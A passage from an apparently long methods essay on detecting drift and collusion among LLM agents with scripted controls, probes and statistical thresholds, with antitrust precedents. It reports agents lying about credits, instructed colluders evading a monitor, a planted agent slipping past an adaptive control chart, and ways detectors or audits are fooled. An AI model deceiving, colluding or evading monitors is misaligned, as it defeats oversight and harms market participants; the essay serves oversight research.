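The estimate can also fail because the same shock can affect LLM agents and scripts differently. Suppose a tool that has always worked starts failing half the time. Scripts use it for 8% of their actions, so their failure rate rises by 4 points. LLM agents use it for 14% of theirs, so their failure rate rises by 7 points. No agent has changed its behaviour, but subtracting the scripts' rise from the LLM agents' rise still leaves 3 points of apparent drift.

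The error can also go the other way. If the LLM agents immediately switch to another tool, the fault adds nothing to their failure rate. All 7 points must then have another cause, and subtracting 4 hides more than half of them.

A simulation in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* shows how large such differences can be. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) had five GPT-4o mini agents ask one another questions. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that kept the first answer they learned fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, while agents that stored newer answers did much better. A script with a fixed list of answers would resemble the first group. If LLM agents also got worse, but more slowly than the script, difference-in-differences would make them appear to improve.

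One remedy is a script that uses each tool as often as the LLM agents did at the start of the run. In the broken-tool example, the script's failure rate would also rise by 7 points, so the calculation would correctly show no drift. Another remedy is to break the tool deliberately at the start of a separate run and measure how each type of agent reacts before the LLM agents can drift. Checking that the two types move in parallel during quiet periods also helps, though it doesn't guarantee that they will react alike to a new shock.

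### Five towns over 15 days

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town, each with ten LLM agents and no scripted agents, for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Every town had the same ten roles and the same rules, starting resources, and weather and news schedules. The agents had more than 120 tools for activities such as voting, blogging and sending messages. They constantly lost energy, had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero.

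| Model | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Kept rising throughout | Moderate, with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Many from the first day | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, with little agreement |

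Much of this divergence is not drift. The Grok agents were already punching one another within hours of the start. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime levelled off because the behaviour had reached saturation or the agents had begun to restrain themselves. But seven of the ten agents died, which also left fewer to commit crimes.

In the Claude town, which had no crimes, an LLM classifier flagged 29 deceptive actions, all on the tenth day or later. The researchers checked the flags against the town's records and confirmed 18 cases in which agents with unspent credits said they had none and asked for help. The other 11 were part of experiments that the agents had declared. The 29 flags came from only about six episodes, so they are weak evidence of drift, but a one-week test would have missed all of them. Their late appearance also complicates the researchers' suggestion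 that early behaviour could predict how a town will turn out.

Agents also behaved differently when they shared a town with agents built on other models. Kade, a Claude agent, broke no rules in the Claude town but committed three violations in the mixed town after a Gemini agent repeatedly set buildings on fire, including Kade's home. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift". However, the difference could come entirely from the other agents, because Kade never faced arson in the Claude town and might have retaliated there too, even on day 1.

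Violations made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the other agents from the effect of the roles, because Grok agents filled all ten roles in the all-Grok town but only three in the mixed one. The conflict mediator, whose instructions recommended physical confrontation, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would be fairer. The published figures also come from one run per town, although the researchers say other runs had similar overall outcomes.

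### What a scripted town would add

The weather, news and rules were the same in every town, so they cannot by themselves explain why the towns differed. A town of scripted agents would show how hard survival was and how much the setup encouraged crime.

For example, ten scripts could recharge whenever their energy was low, apply for credits at every opportunity, and never commit a crime. If all ten survived, that would suggest the agents in the GPT-5-mini town died because they made poor decisions. If most of them died, the town would be dangerous even for sensible, peaceful residents. Tracking the scripts' credits would also show whether credits became scarcer around day 10, when the Claude agents started lying about them.

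A script that chose tools at random would give a baseline crime rate. Three of the roughly 120 tools were for crimes, so about 2.5% of the script's actions would be crimes, if we ignore restrictions on where each tool worked. Violations made up 5.3% of Gemini agents' actions in their own town, about twice that rate, so indiscriminate tool use does not seem to explain their crimes.

A third script could take whichever action most quickly met its most urgent need. The prompt told agents to maintain their "influence" and listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain it, but also warned that violence was criminal. If this script often punched other agents, the town's incentives could explain some of the violence.

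None of these scripts would reveal a model update. The experiment used undated model names, including "claude-sonnet-4-6". Abraham and Bucknall give that name as an example of an alias, which a provider can redirect to a newer version.

### Comparing agents with their own past

Another option is to compare agents with their own earlier behaviour. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes using the first 20 interactions as the baseline and combining 12 measures into a stability index. The measures include how consistent the agents' answers are, which tools they use and how often a person has to intervene. In 847 simulated workflows, the index fell below 0.85 (1 means perfect stability) after a median of 73 interactions. Tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These results come from a simulation of how LLM agents might behave, so they illustrate the method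 but are not evidence of how quickly real agents drift.

Twenty interactions also make a weak baseline. An agent that fails 4% of the time has a 44% chance of not failing in its first 20 interactions, and its normal failure rate would then look like a decline. Early behaviour can be unusual too, as it was while Lee's Claude sellers were still settling on a price. Running scripts on the same sequence of tasks would show how far the index falls when only the tasks change.

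Helm and colleagues object more broadly that agents naturally drift as they interact, "rendering fixed baselines useless". Their method asks every agent the same questions at each step, measures how the answers differ between agents and over time, and condenses the differences into one number for the whole group. A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, raises an alarm when this number moves too far from its reference average, for example by more than three standard deviations.

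When the chart used a fixed reference period, steps 100 to 300, it raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. It raised far fewer with an adaptive reference, which always used the previous 200 steps.

But an adaptive reference can also adjust to harmful changes, so the chart can miss them. The researchers planted an agent that increasingly replaced its answers with a set phrase. The chart detected the change when the shift took 10 steps but mostly missed it when the shift took 800, even though the other agents became less accurate.

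If the monitored number rises in a perfectly straight line, the latest value is always about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the previous 200, however steep the rise, because a steeper rise also increases the standard deviation. A chart with its limits at two or three standard deviations would therefore never raise an alarm.

The objection to fixed baselines applies only partly to scripted controls. A script's rules are fixed, but its results change with the environment, so comparing LLM agents and scripts on the same day can cancel out changes that affect both equally. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, a script that looked up the current answer to every question would stay correct as the facts changed, and the planted agent could not influence it. This requires a reliable source of correct answers, which live systems often lack.

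The objection is stronger when agents learn something useful. LLM sellers that discover what customers want will move away from the scripts for good reasons, and the size of the gap won't distinguish this from harmful drift. It makes sense to use an adaptive chart to catch sudden changes and a comparison with scripts to catch slow ones, and then to investigate what the agents are doing differently.

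### Repeating the same test

Scripts work best alongside *standard probes*, which are identical tests repeated at regular intervals. For example, a researcher could ask an LLM seller what it would charge if its rival cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66. The researcher should ask a saved copy of the seller, so that the question does not enter the original's memory, and also a fresh copy with no history.

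Suppose the seller answers 1.60 on day 1 and 1.85 on day 15. If a fresh copy still answers 1.60 on day 15, the seller's history probably caused the change. If the fresh copy also answers 1.85, the provider has probably changed the model.

The table shows which source of change each check can detect.

| Check | Environment | Other agents | Memory and context | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in a control world | Yes | No | No | No |
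| Replacing an agent's partners with fresh copies | No | Yes | No | No |
| Probing a saved copy of the agent | No | Only through the agent's memory | Yes | Yes |
| Probing a fresh copy | No | No | No | Yes |

Researchers also need to know how much a probe's answers normally vary. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. GPT-4o mini still gave an average of about five to seven different answers per prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B gave two or three. Some of these differences may be only in wording, so it is better to ask for a price or a choice than for free text. Repeating the probe many times on day 1 shows how much variation to expect. Checking more often catches changes sooner but creates more chances for a false alarm.

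Cheaper probes can detect only model updates. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a one-letter prompt and check whether the probabilities the model assigns to the first piece of its reply have changed. In their tests, this could detect a single step of additional training, and they estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the services available to them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's output.

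These cheap probes don't show whether an update matters. A change of hardware could trigger an alarm without affecting any seller's prices, so the researcher still needs the pricing probe. Behavioural probes detect only the behaviour they test for. The Claude agents would have scored perfectly on a weekly test for violence while they were lying about their credits.

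## How many runs, what threshold, and how to test the test

The experiment should be counted as five observations, one per simulated town, even though the towns held 50 agents in total. Agents in the same town react to the same events and to each other, so they are not independent observations.

### Counting worlds instead of agents

Suppose a researcher runs 20 worlds of ten agents each, and the outcomes of two agents in the same world have a correlation of 0.5. The *design effect* measures how much information this dependence costs:

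design effect = 1 + (agents per world − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

The 200 agents then provide as much information as about 36 independent ones (200/5.5). If the researcher compares scripted worlds with LLM worlds but treats every agent as independent, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate will have a rate of about 40%.

Adding agents to each world barely helps. With 100 agents in each of the 20 worlds, the 2,000 agents are worth about 40 independent ones. Split across 200 worlds of ten, the same 2,000 agents are worth about 364.

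Extra rounds in the same world add little for the same reason. Lee split the later part of each pricing run into three 50-round segments and calculated the profit index (0 for competitive profit, 1 for monopoly profit) for each. In markets with four Claude sellers, 97% of the variation was between runs and only 3% between segments of the same run, so three segments gave little more information than one.

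Running one prompt many times also doesn't show how agents would behave under another prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. When they rewrote the agents' persona from a paragraph into a bulleted list, cooperation fell by 76 percentage points. The same change shifted DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation by about 1 point. A conclusion about LLM agents in general therefore needs several prompts and several models as well as many worlds.

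### How many worlds a comparison needs

For two groups of equal size and spread, the usual formula is

worlds per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between worlds)² / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a difference of 0.15 in the profit index when the standard deviation is 0.2, the researcher needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0225, or about 28 worlds per group.

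The answer depends heavily on the standard deviation, which varies between models. The table applies the formula to the variation Lee measured between runs. The last column assumes a scripted control that gives the same result every time.

| Sellers | Standard deviation between runs | Worlds per group to detect 0.15 | LLM worlds if the control never varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.19 | 25 | 13 |
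| Four DeepSeek | 0.40 | 112 | 56 |
| Four GPT | 0.64 | 290 | 145 |

Lee ran each market 20 times. With that many runs, the smallest detectable difference between two groups is about 0.17 if they vary as little as the Claude markets, and about 0.57 if they vary as much as the GPT markets.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. After ten pilot worlds, the true value could easily be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Because the formula squares the standard deviation, the number of worlds needed could be anywhere from half the planned number to more than three times that number.

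These calculations are for averages. Estimating how often a rare cartel forms requires a different calculation. If 28 worlds produce no cartel, the true rate could still be as high as 10%.

### When the scripts always give the same result

A deterministic script in a market without random events produces the same outcome every time, so one run gives as much information as a thousand. The researcher can compare the LLM worlds with that outcome. But a different starting price might have produced a different outcome, so the lack of variation doesn't make the script a good control.

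The standard t-test assumes that both groups vary equally, and it can fail badly here. Suppose 1,000 scripted worlds all give the same result, and the results of 20 LLM worlds vary. Pooling the two groups makes the test underestimate how much the LLM results vary, so small differences appear significant. With no real difference in the averages, it would raise a false alarm nearly 80% of the time. *Welch's t-test* avoids this by estimating each group's variation separately.

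Ye and colleagues used a rank test instead, partly because some of their conditions had no variation. But rank tests can miss a difference in averages. Lee's DeepSeek markets had an average profit index of 0.24 but a median of 0.13, because a few runs ended near monopoly profit. Against scripts that always scored 0.13, a rank test would find no difference, since half the DeepSeek runs were above that value and half below. Plotting every run would reveal these cartels.

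If the market has random events, such as customers arriving at different times, the researcher can give a scripted world and an LLM world the same random seed, so that both face the same luck, and compare them as a pair. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier example needs about 14 pairs instead of 28 worlds per group. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, paired their simulated auctions this way and changed only how strongly the bidders coordinated. With coordination set to zero, the difference was exactly zero, which is a useful check on the software.

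Pairing runs by market seed usually helps less with LLM agents, because the seed doesn't control the randomness in an LLM's output. Cahyono, whose agents had no fixed seed, paired different continuations of the same saved history and tested whether the differences mostly went in one direction. With 15 histories and no ties, at least 12 differences have to go the same way for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

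### Many measures and repeated looks

A pricing experiment can measure prices, profits, retaliation, correlations and the words in the sellers' notes. With ten independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The researcher should choose one main measure and one test before seeing the LLM results, and adjust the p-values of the other tests for how many there are. The *Holm correction* multiplies the smallest of these p-values by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

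Lee's market with one seller from each model appeared less collusive than the single-model markets, but the strength of the evidence depended on the test. On the test Lee designated as primary, the p-value was 0.017, which rose to 0.117 after correction for seven mixtures. On a secondary test, the corrected p-value was 0.049. After correction, the finding is significant only on the secondary test, so it is weaker than it first appears.

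Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. Someone who adds worlds in five equal batches and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time, or about 19% with ten batches. Extending only the experiments that look promising also favours chance results. The researcher can fix the number of worlds in advance or use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold at each check.

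### Setting the threshold with negative controls

A collusion test usually produces a score, and researchers must choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. They can do this with negative controls, which are worlds where collusion cannot occur. They run the test on these worlds, sort the scores, and pick a threshold that few of them exceed. With 99 such worlds, setting the threshold at the 95th lowest score gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in new worlds of the same kind. Setting it at the highest score lowers that limit to 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 worlds, which are easy to run with scripted agents but expensive with LLMs.

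If the test runs after every round, the threshold should apply to each world's highest score, because any round could trigger an alarm. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, did this for groups of three to eight LLM agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In some groups, a hidden subset had instructions to push for the option the evidence did not support. When the researchers set the threshold on honest groups whose instructions used unfamiliar wording, the false-alarm rate was 1.0%, as intended.

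The threshold did not transfer to other settings. Mohsin and Rahman also had groups review computer code. When they moved a detector between the two tasks without resetting its 1% threshold, it raised false alarms 2.5% of the time in one direction and 4.0% in the other. A threshold set in one market therefore needs checking with honest runs in any new market.

Scripts that don't respond to one another can also make the threshold too low, because honest agents are rarely that independent. Xu and colleagues measured how closely pairs of bidders moved together in an auction on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, after removing the effects of public information. To flag only 5% of apparently lawful pairs, they needed a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, which was 20 to 32 times what sampling error alone would suggest. Collecting more data did not lower it. A second set of negative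 controls should therefore use the artificial groups described earlier, whose LLM agents receive the same news but never interact.

The label "honest" needs checking too. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) used an LLM to read sellers' messages, and the LLM flagged nine of ten markets in the "no collusion" condition. The sellers had been talking openly about price floors. They may have colluded without being told to, so some of these flags may have been correct.

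### Measuring sensitivity with planted colluders

With the threshold fixed, positive controls measure the test's *sensitivity*, the share of colluding worlds it catches. A range of scripts is more informative than a single obvious cartel. In Lee's four-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.33, the scripts could be:

| Planted behaviour | Average price posted | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
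| Open collusion: all four charge 2.05 and punish any undercutting | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| Taking turns: one charges 1.50 while the other three charge 2.05 | 1.91 | 0.53 |
| Weak collusion: all four charge 1.40 and punish any undercutting | 1.40 | 0.14 |

The sellers that take turns have the same average price as Lee's Claude sellers, but their prices have a correlation of −0.33 because only one seller's price is low at a time. A test for prices that rise and fall together would miss them. The weak cartel shows whether the test can detect an effect of about the size used in the sample-size calculation.

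*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports how often a statistical test detected planted effects of different sizes in tests of security defences. With four runs per group of an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, it detected an effect of 1 percentage point in 10% of trials, 3 points in 65%, and 5 points in all of them. With nothing planted, it falsely reported an effect in 2.1% of trials. A different test, which compared single runs, did so in up to 22% of trials because some pairs of runs from the same agent happened to differ.

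Learning algorithms can supply intermediate cases that a programmer might not think of. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) trained 1,800 pairs of pricing policies that placed different weights on future profit, and the resulting prices ranged from competitive to above competitive.

Estimates of sensitivity also have a margin of error. A test that catches 18 of 20 planted cartels has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%.

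If an LLM has to take part in the planted behaviour, the researcher should check that it does. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) found that a message intended as a weak positive signal to a simulated population had a negative effect. Denamganaï planted a code in which the first letter of a scripted seller's message signalled to its LLM partner whether to hold or lower its price. The partner followed the code in 97% of hours in an initial check, but in only 57% when the message's words contradicted the letter.

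Denamganaï's test rewords each message without changing its meaning, then measures how much more the partner's response changes than an outsider's. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the gap was 0.48 to 0.59 when the scripted seller used a code and between −0.10 and −0.01 without it. Sellers that collude because they share a reward put no code in their messages, so the test cannot detect them. The results with the scripted seller show that the test can detect a code, but not that LLM sellers would invent one.

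### Why catching a planted cartel is not enough

A detector can learn to recognise the planted instruction to collude instead of the collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman tested *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Their most sensitive probe caught 86% of collusion attempts with 1% false alarms. They also included agents that received the same instruction but refused to collude.

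The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the probe distinguished colluders from refusers. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen innocent agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe scored 1.00 at first but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text the agents were processing, which showed that it had mostly been detecting the instruction. On another team's recordings of agents that colluded without being told to, the probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because those agents discussed their plans openly.

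*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) also found mixed results on collusion without instructions, and three of its probes did no better than chance.

If every scripted cartel charges exactly 2.05 and no honest script does, a test can score perfectly just by detecting that price. The honest controls should therefore include lookalikes that charge high prices for an innocent reason, such as short-sighted best responders whose costs have risen.

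Xu and colleagues prove that bidders can collude without changing any individual bidder's pattern of bids, so a test that examines each bidder's bids separately flags colluding bidders no more often than honest ones.

Planted scripts also don't try to evade detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitor and told colluders to evade it, the monitor caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%. For detectors of malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) similarly notes that detection rates are upper bounds if an attacker knows the detector, but that false-alarm rates do not depend on the attacker.

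### How many alarms are true

Even a sensitive test can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 systems are colluding, and a test has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. It catches 90 of the 100 colluding systems but also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are true.

The table compares this test with Mohsin and Rahman's most sensitive probe at two thresholds, again assuming that 1% of systems collude.

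| Test | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 5% | 90% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Probe, ordinary threshold | 1% | 86% | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 10 | 88% |

The strict threshold misses more colluders, but its alarms are much more reliable. If the ordinary threshold had a false-alarm rate of 4% in a new setting, only about 18% of its alarms would be true. AUROC does not show these differences because it averages over all thresholds.

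The 1% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. In a laboratory trial where half the worlds contain planted cartels, 95% of the example test's alarms would be true, but that is weak evidence of how the test would perform on real systems.

A second test can help if its errors differ from those of the first. If it had the same error rates as the test in the example but its errors were independent, 77% of the systems that both tests flagged would be colluding. The second test would help much less if both tests flagged shared cost increases as cartels.

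### What to report

Incomplete controls are common in research on groups of LLM agents. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited simulations of human societies. Only three of the 34 studies they could evaluate met all six of their standards. When they repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed. They also found that models could identify the experiment from its instructions in nearly half of cases.

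A report on a comparison with scripted agents should include:

1. The number of independent worlds in each group, and how the researcher chose it.
2. The code and starting conditions of every script tried, including those that did not support the conclusion.
3. The main measure and test chosen in advance, the number of other measures tested, and the correction used.
4. The rule for stopping, and every occasion on which the researcher checked the results before then.
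5. The result of every world, with LLM agents and scripts shown separately.
6. The false-alarm rate on negative controls, including honest lookalikes, with its margin of error.
7. The share of planted colluders caught at each strength, using the same threshold, and evidence that the planted behaviour took place.
8. The prompts, model versions and dates, whether the agents recognised the experiment, and whether the result held with other wording and other models.

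## Using scripted controls in live markets and deployed systems

Investigators cannot rerun a live market with scripts in place of its participants, so they have to use a control group that already exists. This can be matched peers, a similar market without the suspected conduct, or the same market before and after a sudden change. Investigations of share dealers and petrol stations have used all three.

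### Missing prices on NASDAQ

Dealers on the US stock market NASDAQ post a price at which they will buy a share and a higher one at which they will sell it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the *inside spread*, is a cost to investors. In the early 1990s, dealers quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as small as $0.125.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers almost never used odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8) for 70 of 100 actively traded shares. With only even eighths, the spread could not fall below $0.25. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250, when a loss of $125 should have been possible.

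The comparison group was 100 stocks of similar price and company size on two US exchanges other than NASDAQ. Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, reports that odd eighths made up over 40% of quotes on those exchanges and under 16% on NASDAQ. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted Christie and Schultz as "unable to offer any other plausible explanation" than collusion.

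But the markets still differed, even though the matched companies were similar. On the exchanges, investors' own orders could compete with dealers' quotes, which NASDAQ did not allow until 1997. NASDAQ brokers also sent many orders to prearranged dealers, so a dealer who offered a better price might win little extra business. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that this practice and the economic characteristics of each share explain the pattern without collusion.

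Other comparisons kept the market rules or the dealers the same. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) report in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that spreads in several of the most active shares fell by nearly 50% after newspapers covered the finding that dealers avoided these quotes in May 1994. Almost all dealers in Apple and Microsoft began using odd eighths at the same time. The market's rules had not changed that week, so they cannot explain the fall, but even dealers who had never colluded might have changed their quotes to avoid suspicion.

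The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) compared the same dealers' quotes on NASDAQ and on Instinet, a private trading network where orders were anonymous. For shares with wide spreads, the dealers used odd eighths in less than 5% of their NASDAQ quotes, but on Instinet they used odd and even eighths about equally for the same shares. The dealers and shares were the same, but the two systems differed in more than anonymity. Instinet did not accept retail investors, and a better price there did not become the new best price on NASDAQ, at which all dealers would have felt obliged to trade with their customers. Fear of retaliation is therefore not the only possible explanation for the difference in quotes. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later also found that dealers used odd price steps more often in anonymous quotes.

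The strongest evidence came from inside the firms. The SEC's staff spent more than 18 months on the investigation and reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations. Traders testified that senior colleagues had trained them to use only even eighths whenever a dealer's own spread was $0.75 or more. Some dealers who broke the convention faced harassment from others. The price comparison gave investigators a reason to look, but it could not have shown how dealers learned or enforced the convention.

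### Petrol stations without a rival

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened when German petrol stations began using pricing software. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use it, so the researchers inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how they set prices.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same main title. They tracked four habits: how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

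Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to estimate whether head office was encouraging adoption. Head office's decision should affect whether a station adopts the software, but should not depend on that station's circumstances. The researchers estimated that adoption raised profit margins by about 15%.

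Software could raise margins just by predicting demand better. Stations with no local rival help test this, because they can also benefit from better predictions but have no neighbour to coordinate with. Their margins did not rise after they adopted the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40%.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to match an increase. Matching cuts would discourage undercutting, but a simple copying script would have the same effect. The delay could reflect learning by either the software or its owners, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes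 that collusion among human sellers took a similar time to develop.

The comparison is imperfect because a station with no rival in its postcode may still compete with one across the boundary. The estimates also depend on how the researchers identify adopters. The draft classed about 30% of stations as adopters and found a 9% increase in margins. Even so, the comparison group is well chosen, since non-adopters in the same market would have been a worse control because of interference, where adoption by some stations can affect the prices of others. Lee cites research in which prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology.

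### Screens and peer groups

Competition authorities also run *screens*, statistical tests that flag suspicious markets or firms for investigation. OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) distinguishes two types. Structural screens test for conditions that make collusion easier, such as few sellers and transparent prices. Behavioural screens test for signs of collusion, such as stable market shares or prices that hardly vary and do not respond to costs.

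Brazil's competition authority, CADE, uses a tool called Cérebro to search government procurement records for patterns such as firms taking turns to win contracts. In 2018, CADE opened its first investigation based on the tool's findings. Screens like this rarely provide enough proof of a cartel on their own, and OECD (2013) notes that they cannot distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion. Cartels may also be rare, so many of a screen's alarms can be false.

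Screens designed for human firms may also fail on automated ones. A scripted seller that charges 1.40 in every round would trigger a screen for unusually stable prices. Running a proposed screen on harmless scripts would expose such false alarms.

Fraud investigators use a related method called *peer-group analysis*. They find accounts that behaved alike in the past and flag any that later diverge from the others. Suppose 50 credit-card customers used to spend similar amounts each month, and in December 49 of them double their spending while one spends five times as much as usual. Investigators would flag only that one account, because the other 49 still match each other.

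Comparing agents with their peers works less well when the whole group changes together. If 20 purchasing agents run on the same LLM and an update makes them all accept prices 10% higher, each will still match its peers. A scripted purchasing agent with a fixed price limit would not change with them. If sellers' costs and the script's results stayed the same, a growing gap between the script's results and those of the LLM agents would suggest that the LLM agents had changed.

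### Three ways to use a script in a live system

A script can take part in the live system as a *fixed participant*. For example, a scripted buyer could request the same product from the same LLM sellers every day and record their prices, delivery times and refusals. If the offers got worse, the buyer's own behaviour could not be the reason, although changes in costs or demand might be. Two scripted sellers that differ only in whether they undercut the usual price could be used to test for retaliation. On NASDAQ, a scripted dealer quoting odd eighths could have recorded refused trades but not angry phone calls.

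*Learning to Charge More* (2025) also shows that learning algorithms can sustain collusive prices without retaliation, so a lack of retaliation would not rule out such prices.

A *shadow agent* receives the same information as the LLM agent and records what it would have done, but never acts. In the two-seller market from the earlier examples, suppose both LLMs charge 1.92. A shadow running the short-sighted best-response rule would record 1.66 each round, so the LLM's price is 0.26 above the price that would maximise immediate profit. But this gap understates how far prices would fall without the LLMs. Two best responders that set prices would react to each other and settle at 1.47, which is 0.45 below the LLMs' price.

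*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes that regulators make a similar comparison by auditing a seller's records with a test like the swap-regret test described earlier. The audit needs evidence about what other prices would have earned, and a seller that always charges 1.92 leaves no record of how much it would sell at 1.66. The audit therefore requires the seller to try every price occasionally or to use an algorithm that performs reliably well in its market.

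*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that sellers can pass such an audit by overstating their costs. In the two-seller market, if each unit cost about 1.53 to make instead of 1.00, the most profitable reply to a rival charging 1.92 would be to charge 1.92 as well. A shadow agent given the false cost would therefore recommend the same price as the colluding LLM.

The third option is a *simulated copy* of the market, which makes control worlds and forced price cuts possible again. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms this way before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. The results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated customers and competitors behave like real ones.

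| Use | Main cost | Main risk | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed participant | Real purchases or trades | It may affect the market or break trading rules | Whether others treat the same behaviour differently over time | What the market would be like without LLMs |
| Shadow agent | Access to the LLM agent's information | Low, if it has no means of acting | How each LLM decision differs from a fixed rule | How others would have reacted to the rule |
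| Simulated copy | Building and checking the simulation | Conclusions that do not hold in the real market | What happens when scripts replace every LLM | Whether real customers would behave the same way |

Shadow agents are the sensible starting point for most live systems because they are cheap and cannot disturb anyone.

### Trading rules and test orders

Financial firms in the EU already have to test each algorithmic trading strategy before deploying it and after any material change, as Linklaters' *MiFID II* explains. In February, the EU's financial markets regulator published non-binding guidance on these duties (ESMA, 2026). The guidance defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that the underlying rules do not mention AI, but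 that firms should consider its influence in their annual self-assessments.

UK rules require firms to check that their algorithms work properly with each trading venue and to simulate extreme market conditions, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Firms also need a "kill switch" that immediately withdraws unfilled orders. CMS's *FCA* reports that the UK regulator reviewed selected firms and found that compliance varied considerably.

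These tests mainly check whether one firm's algorithm will malfunction or disrupt trading. An algorithm could pass them and still keep prices high in concert with its rivals, and none of the requirements above includes a comparison with scripts. Firms may also find it hard to meet the duty to retest an LLM after a material change, because its provider may update the model without telling them.

A scripted agent in a financial market creates legal risk if it places orders only to see how others react. US law prohibits *spoofing*, which is placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade. EU law prohibits orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it lists small "ping orders", which traders use to detect hidden orders, as a possible sign of manipulation. A research purpose would not necessarily be a defence. It is safer for the firm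 to get legal advice and the trading venue's approval beforehand, and to place only orders it is willing to see filled. A shadow agent avoids this risk because it places no orders.

### A competition authority's simulation

Neves and Bussmann, two staff members of CADE's Cérebro project, simulated a market in which pairs of LLM sellers set prices for up to 400 rounds (*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, *Stanford Computational Antitrust*, 2026). Each unit cost $2 to make. If a seller charged p and its rival charged r, it sold 1,400 − 200p + 100r units. Each seller earned $3,200 per round if both charged the competitive price of $6, and $3,600 if both charged the monopoly price of $8.

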